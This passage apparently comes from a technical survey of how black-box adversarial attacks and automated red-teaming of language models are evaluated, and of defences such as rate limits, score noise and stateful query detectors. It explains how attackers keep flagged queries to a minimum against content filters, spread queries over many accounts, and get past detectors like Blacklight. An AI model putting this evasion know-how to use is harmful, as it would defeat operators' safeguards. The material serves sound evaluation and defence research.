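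With a random sample, a tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. The judge would flag 2.88% of the answers, and (2.88 − 2)/(90 − 2) gives the true rate of 1%. This correction fails after a search, because the judge is more likely than average to be wrong about the selected inputs. Lee and colleagues suggested raising the score needed to count as a failure, or having people label some of the answers. A higher threshold may not help much if the search can find false alarms with high scores.

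The problem is worse if the judge that guides the search also measures its success. The evolutionary prompt search in *REPRO* (2026) stops when a judge accepts a candidate, and the published success rates come from the same judge. The paper reports a partial check, using the scoring instructions of two public benchmarks, and describes re-scoring by a judge not used in the search as the most valuable next step. *Red-Bandit* (2025) reports such a check. Its red-teaming models learned from one safety classifier's scores, while a second classifier and a keyword test measured the results. Good results on both make it less likely that the models had only exploited the first classifier. However, separate judges can still make the same mistakes, so people should also read a random sample of the supposed failures.

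### Choosing test questions

Many developers test each new model on the same questions, and running or grading all of them can cost thousands of dollars. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, fitted a Gaussian process to scores on such questions, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. They used separate acquisition functions for estimating the error rate and finding failures. To estimate the error rate, the program picks the question that most reduces the variance of the predicted average score. This choice doesn't depend on the answers, so the tester can select a whole batch in advance. To find failures, the program considers only questions that the tested model will plausibly get wrong and picks the one with the largest variance.

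The kernel needs a measure of similarity between questions, and embeddings can give a misleading one. Two word problems about sharing apples may differ only in their numbers, 12 and 4 in one and 1,237 and 41 in the other. Their embeddings are probably almost identical, but a model might solve only the first. If the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.95, testing the first reduces the standard error for the second by 69%, so the search may never test the second.

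Huang and colleagues had a better measure of similarity for questions that other models had already answered. It treats two questions as similar if the same models tend to fail on both. The table shows how far the estimates of Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate were from the true rate, in percentage points, when the tester used 1% of the questions.

| Benchmark | Random sample | Gaussian process with embeddings | Gaussian process with other models' results |
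|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 6.2 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Questions about images (GQA) | 5.2 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| Detecting toxic messages (ToxicChat) | 6.4 | 12.5 | 0.2 |

The method did better than random sampling on all nine benchmarks when it used other models' results, but worse on seven of them when it used embeddings. The embedding figures are noisy, though, and with a different starting assumption about the error rate, the method did better than random sampling on six of the nine using the same embeddings.

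When the estimate drew on other models' results, it often came within one percentage point of the true value after only one or two questions. An estimate from so few questions must rest almost entirely on the earlier models' results, and a tester who doesn't know the true value cannot tell when the estimate is accurate. Its accuracy also depends on choosing similar models. In one test, using results from the dissimilar Gemma 3 12B led to errors of more than 10 points, while closely related models gave errors below 1 point. Huang and colleagues therefore group models by their past results, use only those in the target's group, and give no estimate if the group has fewer than three. A new model with an unusual weakness could still look normal on the few questions it answers.

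A more cautious approach uses a smaller model only to decide how many questions of each kind to test. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model guided the choice of items for testing a 70-billion-parameter model on text classification, and importance weights corrected the estimate for this selection. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this importance-weighted method did no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers. If the small model is confident about a question that is hard for the large one, the method rarely selects the question but gives it a very large weight when it does, much like the single ordinary failure in the chatbot example.

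Their own method has the small model answer every question ten times and sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then tests a random sample from each group, with a size proportional to

Nₕ · (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75),

where Nₕ is the number of questions in group h and pₕ is the average share of the ten answers that agree. Weighting each group's result by its size gives an estimate that is right on average, however bad the small model is. The square root is at most 0.5, so the method never samples one group more than about 1.7 times as heavily as another, apart from rounding. This limits the damage from a misleading small model, but also the possible gain.

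The method matched the precision of random sampling with 22 questions instead of 30 for GPT-5.4 on graduate-level science, using GPT-5.4 Nano as the small model. Across four pairs of models, it needed 22.9% fewer graded answers on average. On one benchmark of 3,000 questions, the small model had to produce 30,000 answers to cut the number of graded answers from 200 to 144. That is worthwhile only if grading is expensive, for instance because it requires an expert.

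### Failures too rare to sample

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that with a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can cause many failures. Random sampling cannot measure such a rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) presents a method that learns which test inputs are likely to cause errors, samples more of them, and reweights the results. The method also draws some inputs from the original distribution, which prevents extreme weights. In the chatbot example, if half of the 1,000 prompts came from normal use and half from the search, no weight could exceed 2, and the standard error would fall from 0.31 to 0.14 points.

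Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often a language model produces a runaway answer of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). Their method reaches this rare event in stages:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the first threshold.
2. Repeatedly make small random changes to the kept prompts, accepting a change only if the answer still reaches the threshold, until there are 900 more.
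3. Keep the 100 with the longest answers again, which sets a higher threshold, and return to step 2. Stop when the next threshold would reach 20,000 tokens.

Each threshold passed multiplies the probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.03%. It took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%, and in nearly every case hidden reasoning had used up the whole limit, so the user would have seen no text. Eshra and colleagues compared the estimates with random sampling in four configurations and found that they agreed, but did not check much smaller probabilities.

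These rates apply to an artificial set of prompts. The method uses an open model's embeddings to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. Generating the prompts with a different open model changed the estimate for one target, Nemotron Nano, from 54.5% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a comparison of models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often users will see a runaway answer.

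In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) focus on partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. They don't need to train a separate model to propose samples, but they need access to the target's internal representations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a limited set of test queries to the much larger number that a model receives after release. The forecast assumes that both sets come from the same distribution. Developers can come close to this by using records of past conversations, which outside testers usually don't have.

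## Judging a claim of query efficiency

Papers that introduce an attack usually report its success rate and query count, and conclude that it is more efficient than earlier attacks. Both numbers depend on choices that differ between papers, so a reader can check eight things before comparing them.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, and has substitutes or similar training data |
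| Feedback | All scores, the top few, or only a label |
| Perturbation limit | The norm and the size, and whether every method had to meet the same limit |
| Query budget | The cap per input, and whether the average includes failures |
| Baselines | Whether rival methods had the same access and feedback, and whether the researchers reran them or copied published figures |
| Tuning | Whether the rivals' settings suited this particular test |
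| Number of inputs | How many there were, and whether they include inputs the target already got wrong |
| Computing time | How long the attack takes between queries, and on what hardware |

### Averages that leave out failures

Suppose method A fools a classifier on 60 of 100 photographs, with an average of 50 queries per success, and method B does so on 95, with an average of 150. A looks three times as efficient. But if the budget was 1,000 queries per photograph, every failure used up 1,000 queries. The averages per photograph attempted are then

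A: (60 × 50 + 40 × 1,000) / 100 = 430

B: (95 × 150 + 5 × 1,000) / 100 = 192.5.

At the price of $2.40 per thousand queries mentioned earlier, the whole test would cost $103 with A and $46 with B.

B may even need fewer queries than A on every photograph that A solved. If B takes 40 queries on each of those 60 and 339 on each of the other 35 it solved, its average over successes is still 150. A budget of 100 queries would turn those 35 slow successes into failures and lower B's average to 40. A small budget can therefore make an attack look fast.

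The corrected average depends on the budget too. In this example, A would have the lower average if each failure counted as fewer than about 321 queries. A success-against-queries curve avoids this problem by showing the share of inputs on which the attack has succeeded within any given number of queries, so readers can look up the success rate at their own budget. If two curves cross, the better method depends on the budget.

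Lord and colleagues published such curves. They also reported medians instead of means, because a few very difficult images can dominate a mean. A median should cover all the inputs attempted, with each failure counted as more than the budget. One version of their attack succeeded on only 38% of images, so its median is "failure".

They estimated the uncertainty of each median by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing images at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the median to see how much it varies. Where a test attacks each photograph with nine different target classes, as Ru and colleagues did, the bootstrap should draw photographs, each with all nine of its attacks, because some photographs are harder to attack than others and so the nine attacks are not independent.

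### Rivals with the same knowledge

Suya and colleagues sorted the 164 attacks in their review by four aspects of what the attacker knows:

- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt
- how much each answer reveals
- how closely the attacker's own data resemble the target's training data
- whether there are enough of these data to train a useful model

Ready-made models complicate the last two, because someone who downloads a model trained on the target's data benefits from that data without having it.

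This classification exposed an unfair comparison. ODS-RGF, a 2020 attack that takes its search directions from substitutes, had beaten Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four substitutes in about the simplest way. They first tried adversarial examples made on the substitutes, then ran the ordinary Square Attack on the images where these failed.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
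|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no substitutes | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four substitutes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack, four substitutes | 100% | 117 |

If the images left for Square Attack were of average difficulty, the transferred examples must have worked on about 95% of all the images. The original comparison therefore showed that substitutes are useful, but not that ODS-RGF uses them well.

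A fair comparison should also include attacks that use less information than the one being tested. In the top-k experiment described in the introduction, for example, an attack that used the top score mostly did worse than one that ignored it. Only one of the 164 attacks had been designed for top-k answers, so beating that one alone would have shown little.

Published figures are convenient baselines, but they rarely come from tests that match the new one. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) compares an attack capped at 3,500 queries with published results for caps of 10,000. The lower cap doesn't give the new attack an unfair advantage, because the attack succeeded on every image. However, its largest pixel changes were slightly bigger than its rivals', which may explain some of the saving in queries. *STROKE* (2026),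 which presents an attack that covers small parts of an image, handles this better by putting copied figures in one table, with a warning that they are not fully matched, and reruns on the same images and hardware in another.

### Settings, sample size and running time

Lord and colleagues found that an older attack's settings can matter more than its design. When they ran P-RGF, a 2019 hybrid that ODS-RGF was meant to improve on, with ODS-RGF's default settings, its median on VGG-16 fell from 128 queries to 48. The table gives median queries for attacks with a single substitute model. Each attack succeeded on at least 95% of images.

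| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, own settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| P-RGF, ODS-RGF's settings | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| ODS-RGF | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| SimBA-ODS, own settings | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA-ODS, different step length | 15 | 11 | 36 |

Most of ODS-RGF's apparent advantage over the older P-RGF disappeared, and on ResNet-50 P-RGF was now twice as fast. Changing one number made SimBA-ODS about eight times as fast. A new method that needs half as many queries as a rival with default settings may therefore be no better.

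Whether a test used enough inputs is easier to judge. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks. To check the results, it used five different sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with one photograph per class in each set. The attacks' ranking stayed the same and their success rates hardly changed, although results for individual photographs varied widely. With 100 photographs, a success rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. Some tests on commercial services used only three to five images. An attack that works on half of all images would succeed on five out of five about 3% of the time.

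Ranking attacks by running time instead of number of queries can reverse their order. Suya and colleagues reran the label-only attack that uses Bayesian optimisation and compared it with RayS, a label-only random search. The paper that introduced the Bayesian attack didn't include RayS, which had appeared at the same conference a year earlier. On Inception-v3, the Bayesian attack succeeded more often for the same small number of queries, but RayS succeeded much more often in the same running time. When the target returned all its scores, Square Attack beat the corresponding Bayesian attack on both measures.

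Their reruns also raise doubts about how well some results can be reproduced. In these reruns, the label-only Bayesian attack produced no targeted adversarial examples within the query limit. The published code of Ru and colleagues ran extremely slowly, and its attack failed. The original results may still be correct, but other researchers cannot easily build on them.

Square Attack's first query, which adds a random pattern without any feedback, fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of the images. This suggests using a single random perturbation as a baseline, which many papers leave out. An untargeted attack may owe much of its high success rate and very low median query count to images that the model would misclassify with almost any added noise. Suya and colleagues recommend harder tests, with target classes, small perturbation limits or adversarially trained models.

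### Where the rankings stand

In BlackboxBench, the best attacks in both query-based categories use substitute models. MCG ranks first among score-based attacks, closely followed by P-RGF, and CISA ranks first among label-only attacks. Their lead depends on the attacker having a good substitute. For an attacker without one, the relevant results are those for random search, where Square Attack is best against targets that return scores and RayS is best against targets that return only labels.

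Results also depend on the target model. Zheng and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were generally harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and in more recent tests by Song and colleagues, MCG did far worse against newer architectures. A ranking of attacks based on a ResNet-50 may therefore not hold for newer models.

BlackboxBench covers methods published up to 2023, and there seems to be no equally broad ranking of later ones. The Superpixel Attack and RIBA papers compare their methods with Square Attack, but not with each other, and the gains were small or mixed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks that use the target's gradients. It gives every attack the same budget and measures how close each comes to the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. This approach would also suit black-box attacks because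 it doesn't depend on one arbitrary perturbation limit, but the best known change may still be far from the smallest possible one.

### What a query costs

A query count is a good measure of cost only if all queries cost the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, pointed out that this is not true of content filters. A platform may accept thousands of harmless pictures from one account but suspend the account after a few prohibited ones. They wrote the attacker's cost as

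cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number that the filter flags, c₀ the basic cost of a query, and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one. In their tests of existing label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier, which treated the original class as prohibited, between 50% and 84% of the queries would have been flagged.

Many of these attacks find the decision boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, so about half their queries are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues instead approached the boundary in small steps from the unflagged side and stopped at the first flagged query. With 1,000 possible positions, halving takes 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged, while small steps take about 500 queries on average, of which only one is flagged.

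Whether this saves money depends on the attack. On a commercial detector of sexual images, RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged, so it is cheaper if a flag costs at least about as much as one ordinary query. For HopSkipJump, an attack that minimises the ℓ₂ norm, the modification avoided about 340 flagged queries on ImageNet but added 1.1 million ordinary ones. It is cheaper only if a flag costs at least about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues guessed from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the modified HopSkipJump could be cheaper or more expensive than the original.

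Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) objected in *Rewriting the Budget* that unflagged queries also add up. They assumed that an account on X can make 2,400 posts a day and loses its access after ten violations. An ordinary label-only attack would then lose an account after about 20 posts. A modified attack might make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts and the million unflagged ones about 400, if the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit. They therefore adjusted the search to how much more a flagged query counts than an unflagged one. If it counts c times as much, each query tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the unflagged end of the interval. The search therefore halves the interval when c is 1 and takes small steps when c is very large. When c was 1,000, halving used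 about 2.5 times as many queries as the adjusted search, with each flagged query counted as 1,000.

Both cost estimates rely on published rules and on guesses about how platforms enforce them. The commercial detector charged the same price for every query and didn't penalise flagged ones. A platform that also looks for series of similar queries could stop an attack sooner.

### Rounding and preprocessing

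Deployed systems can also be harder to fool than benchmark models. Debenedetti and colleagues tested 200 images on the commercial detector and typically had to change pixel values by 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, which people can see, compared with 8 in their benchmarks. They thought rounding was the likely reason, because the detector accepted only whole-number pixel values and the original attacks locate the boundary much more precisely.

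Many systems also compress or resize images before classifying them. *MissClick* (2026) tested attacks on two models that locate where to click in a screenshot. Without preprocessing, the untargeted attack succeeded about 75% of the time on one model and 73% on the other. Either JPEG compression or a slight blur reduced these rates to below 21% and 17%, and cut targeted success to below 5% on both models. Preprocessing also lowered accuracy on unaltered screenshots by up to five percentage points. The attack did not take the preprocessing into account, however, and the paper notes that an adapted one might do better. Unlike an attack developed entirely on a substitute, a search that queries the complete system adapts to preprocessing automatically because every answer reflects it.

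### Do real attackers work this way?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no incidents involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first, so the lower count may have taken much more human effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial attacks and defences at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included people's time.

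They also describe Facebook's multi-layer spam detection. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision draws on several layers and is not immediate, so an attacker may not be able to tell which change affected it. Even a method that needs only 50 queries may not get 50 usable answers from such a system.

Later papers support this view. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malicious intent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors, and adds that outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query these detectors. But this is weak evidence that such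 attacks never happen, because filters don't record when they have been fooled. Apruzzese and colleagues also say that they cannot yet prove their claim.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers expect defences to be almost perfect but accept attacks with implausible assumptions. Its example is an attack that helps a hospital employee hide unauthorised access to patient records among covering requests. The attack assumes the employee knows the internals of the detection model and at least part of the access log. When the employee had 30% of the log instead of all of it, the share of covering requests that escaped detection fell from 100% to 25%. Even 30% of the log is about 24,700 requests a week, while a doctor typically sees about 140 patients a week.

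The best-known argument for worst-case testing comes from Athalye and colleagues, whom Eykholt and colleagues quote. Athalye's group had shown that most of the defences they examined merely hid the gradients and failed once an attacker adapted to them, so they considered it meaningless to limit a test to a few thousand attack steps. The history of label-only attacks also supports their position, since the first one needed over 100,000 queries and later ones needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer. A classifier that withstands 1,000 queries from today's attacks may therefore fail against the same number from a later one.

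*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) more directly addresses the claim that real attackers don't use gradients. It suggests that an attacker could carry out much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best one. If so, a gradient-based test would still show which weaknesses such an attacker could find, though not how long finding them would take.

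People responsible for a classifier can see how much the other protections help by running a worst-case white-box test and then attacking the complete system on a realistic budget. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

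## Limiting and detecting repeated queries

A classifier's operator can interfere with an attacker's search at several points in the loop of querying the classifier, fitting a surrogate model and choosing the next input.

| Measure | What it disturbs | Cost to honest users | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded scores, top-k answers or labels only | The answer to each query | Less information about how sure the classifier is | Run the best score-based and the best label-only attacks |
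| Random noise or altered scores | Fitting the model | Wrong labels or misleading scores | Measure accuracy and calibration, and let the attacker average repeated answers |
| Rate limits and prices | Repeating the loop | Delays and fees for heavy users | Give the attack the budget of several accounts |
| Adversarial training | The objective itself | More errors on ordinary inputs | Run white-box, transfer and query-based attacks |
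| Detection of similar queries | Repeating the loop | Rejected queries or suspended accounts | Mix attacks into real traffic |

### Less informative answers

A given attack needs more queries when the classifier returns only labels. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran a score-based and a label-only version of the same targeted attack. With only labels, the median number of queries rose from 1,961 to 6,447 on a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 10,213 to more than 100,000 on an ImageNet classifier. But attackers can switch to a method designed for labels, such as HopSkipJump, which needed a median of 957 queries on CIFAR-10 and 12,625 on ImageNet. The comparison is only approximate because HopSkipJump used a different norm.

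Rounding a classifier's scores hides only small changes. If a service rounds to two decimals, an attacker cannot see a score fall from 0.914 to 0.906, but can see it fall to 0.84. Rounding therefore probably does little to hinder a search that takes large steps. Returning only the k highest-scoring classes mainly hinders targeted attacks.

Less detailed answers are a problem for honest users who need to know how sure the classifier is. *Random Logit Scaling* gives the examples of medical decisions and programs that detect unfamiliar images by the small gap between the top two scores. An operator who restricts the answers should also test attacks that ignore scores, because these can do better than attacks that use them, as in the top-k comparison by Suya and colleagues.

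### Noise and altered scores

An operator can add random noise to the input, to the features inside the network or to the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes multiplying all the logits by one random number between 0.5 and 10, drawn anew for each query. This preserves the order of the classes, and so the label, but changes the margin, which is the difference between the class probabilities. With two classes whose logits differ by 1, the true margin is 0.46, but the attacker sees a value between 0.24 and almost 1. An attack step that reduces the difference between the logits to 0.9 lowers the true margin by only 0.04, which is easy to miss among such large fluctuations.

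Noise of this kind averages out, as in random simulations, so an attacker can recover the signal by repeating each query. The table shows the success rate of Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier after 1,000 steps, using either one query per step or the average of ten. Calibration error is the typical gap between the classifier's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. It was 2.7% without a defence.

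| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | Calibration error | Success, one query per step | Success, ten per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the input | 0.8 | 3.0% | 57% | 83% |
| Noise in the features | 0.6 | 2.7% | 59% | 72% |
| Noise in the logits | 0.4 | 2.6% | 57% | 70% |
| Random scaling of the logits | 0 | 4.0% | 40% | 55% |

Random scaling gave the best protection, but it made the scores less trustworthy and does nothing against label-only attacks. All four defences work better when combined with a limit on queries, because an attacker who averages ten answers needs ten times as many queries for each step.

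*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) proposes a deterministic defence. It calculates changes to the scores that would point the attacker in a wrong direction, and returns the same altered scores every time without changing the top label. With at most 1,000 queries under an ℓ∞ limit, Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99% to 31%, compared with 47% for random scaling. However, honest users receive more distorted scores. On ImageNet, the altered scores differed from the true ones by an average of 0.58, summed over all classes, so the defence moved about 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others.

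The same paper shows why researchers should test a defence against attackers who know about it. On a vision transformer, Square Attack had a 27% success rate against AAA, an older defence that also alters scores, and 34% against the new one. The better of two adapted attacks had a 41% success rate against AAA and 30% against the new defence. Earlier researchers had designed those two attacks for random defences and for AAA, so an attack designed for the new defence might do better.

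### Rate limits and prices

A rate limit restricts how often an attacker can query the classifier without changing its answers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, reported that Google's image service then allowed 1,800 queries per minute and charged $1.50 per thousand. An attack with 1,000 queries would have taken 33 seconds and cost $1.50, so neither the rate limit nor the price would have hindered it much.

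A limit of 1,000 queries per day would stretch an attack with 6,447 queries over a week, but a shop would also need 50 days to label 50,000 product photographs. The attacker can also open more accounts, so the limit works only if each account requires something hard to get in bulk, such as a valid credit card or phone number. Limits and prices apply to queries and not to the attacker's own computing time, so they favour attackers who use surrogates.

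### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the function that the attacker minimises, ideally so that no input within the perturbation limit has a negative margin. Chen and colleagues tried a version that trains on adversarial examples made with several other models. It reduced the success rate of transferred examples from 74% to 14% for the fast gradient sign method and from 59% to 16% for a stronger attack. However, honest users would get more wrong answers, because the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

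This training did little against an attacker who could query the classifier many times. A label-only attack still succeeded on 95% of images, using about 20,000 queries on average. Other adversarially trained classifiers have done better, including those against which the hybrid attacks described earlier mostly failed when given 1,000 queries. An operator therefore can't infer that a classifier resists one kind of attack by testing it against another.

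### How a detector recognises an attack

To find a small change that fools the classifier, an attacker usually sends many slightly different versions of one picture. Honest users rarely do this. A stateful detector remembers past queries and looks for such near-duplicates. Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues developed, handles each picture as follows:

1. It rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 50, which removes most tiny changes.
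2. It writes the pixel values in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it. At each position it computes a hash, a code that changes completely if any value in the window changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 windows.
3. It sorts the hashes numerically, keeps the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint, and stores them.
4. It compares the fingerprint with all the stored ones, and flags the query if more than 25 hashes match those of any earlier picture.
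5. It rejects flagged queries, and empties the store at regular intervals, for example once a day.

Each pixel value lies in at most 20 windows, so changing one value rarely affects more than one or two of the 50 hashes. Two unrelated photographs share almost no hashes. A million fingerprints take up about two gigabytes, and the operator doesn't have to keep the users' pictures.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four classifiers. It detected every attack, four of them after an average of two to seven queries and the fifth after an average of 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

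The earlier detector of Chen and colleagues looks for clusters of similar queries instead of single matches. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the detector measures the average distance from a new query to the 50 most similar ones from the same user. If the average is small, the detector flags an attack and the operator closes the account. Li and colleagues preferred rejecting queries to closing accounts, because attackers can open new accounts and a rejected query harms an honest user much less than a closed account. Blacklight also compares queries from all users, so it can recognise an attack spread over several accounts.

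### False alarms

Every such detector needs a threshold for how similar queries must be to raise an alarm. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that the accepted rate of false alarms limits how loose this threshold can be, and therefore how far apart an attacker's queries can be and still raise an alarm. This agreed with their measurements on two detectors, where catching more attack queries always meant flagging more legitimate ones, and the trade-off became worse as the attack queries spread out.

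Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that 0.1% of honest queries would raise an alarm, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. At 0.1%, a service that receives one million honest queries a day would get 1,000 false alarms, which would take about 83 hours to review at five minutes each.

The share of alarms that are false depends partly on how many queries the attackers send. Suppose ten attackers send 1,000 queries each on the same day, and the detector flags all but the first query from each attacker. This produces 9,990 true alarms, which are 91% of all alarms. If the attackers need only 15 queries each, there are 140 true alarms, which are only 12% of all alarms, even though the detector is just as accurate.

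Acting only on repeated alarms could help. If 10,000 honest users each send 100 queries a day and false alarms are independent, only about 46 users will cause two or more alarms in a day. But false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because someone who uploads frames from a fixed camera sends hundreds of near-duplicates and may cause hundreds of alarms.

### Adding the sequence of scores

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tries to separate attacks from such harmless series. Its detector first groups similar queries, using a looser threshold than would be practical without a second phase. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the second phase examines the classifier's scores for the class it gave the first picture. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so these scores tend to drift, while the scores for frames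 from a fixed camera should mostly fluctuate at random. The detector applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation between successive values, and flags the group if a correlation that strong would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time. The operator can run this test even if users see only labels, because the classifier computes the scores anyway.

The main experiment used five attacks, two of them score-based, and ran each from 20 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images. The researchers mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The table shows the average share of attack queries that each detector flagged and the share of legitimate queries it flagged by mistake.

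| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, honest | ImageNet, attack | ImageNet, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills, which made up 29% of the honest queries. Li and colleagues had measured a false-positive rate below 0.1% on ordinary test images. A rate measured on one mix of images is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a service whose users send a different mix. Even the new detector, with its 6% rate, would produce 60,000 false alarms on a million honest queries a day, if they included the same share of near-duplicates as this test.

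The stills in this experiment were in random order, which would hide gradual changes such as fading daylight. A second experiment used successive stills, as well as copies of one picture with random noise. For each dataset, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 honest ones. With only 300 honest sequences, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. The detector needs little computing time, taking about two and a half minutes to check a series of 30,000 ImageNet queries.

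### Short attacks and attacks without queries

The two-phase detector recognised attacks after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The detector of Chen and colleagues needs 50 queries to compare before it can raise an alarm. The best attack with a substitute model and a Gaussian process needed about 15 queries to succeed on CIFAR-10, so it can finish before that detector responds.

Even a detector that can react at once has fewer chances to catch a short attack. If it catches each query with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, it misses an attack of 15 queries 21% of the time but almost never misses one of 1,000. A detector that compares pairs of queries has only 105 pairs to compare in the shorter attack, instead of 499,500, and a trend in 15 scores is harder to distinguish from chance.

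Li and colleagues simulated short attacks by keeping only some of the queries from longer ones. Blacklight detected all the attacks when 500 queries remained. When only ten remained, it detected 31% of one label-only attack and 48% of another, but at least 91% of each of the other three. The remaining queries from those three were apparently still similar enough to match.

A detector of repeated queries can't catch an adversarial example made entirely on a substitute, because the attacker submits only the finished image, once, and the detector has no earlier version to compare it with. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend combining detection with adversarial training. If the attacker trains the substitute on the target's own answers, the queries used to collect those answers can be detected. Hooda and colleagues cite a detector for this kind of copying that forced an attacker to open as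 many as 65 accounts to copy one model. Such a detector can't help if the attacker downloads a suitable model instead.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers have weakened published detectors by adapting to them. An evaluation must therefore include attackers who know how the detector works, have tried to defeat it, and continue after the first alarm. It should report how many of them produce a working adversarial example, because a detector can flag every attack and still let most of them succeed. It must also measure the false-alarm rate at the same settings on the service's own traffic, including traffic from users who have good reasons to send nearly identical pictures.
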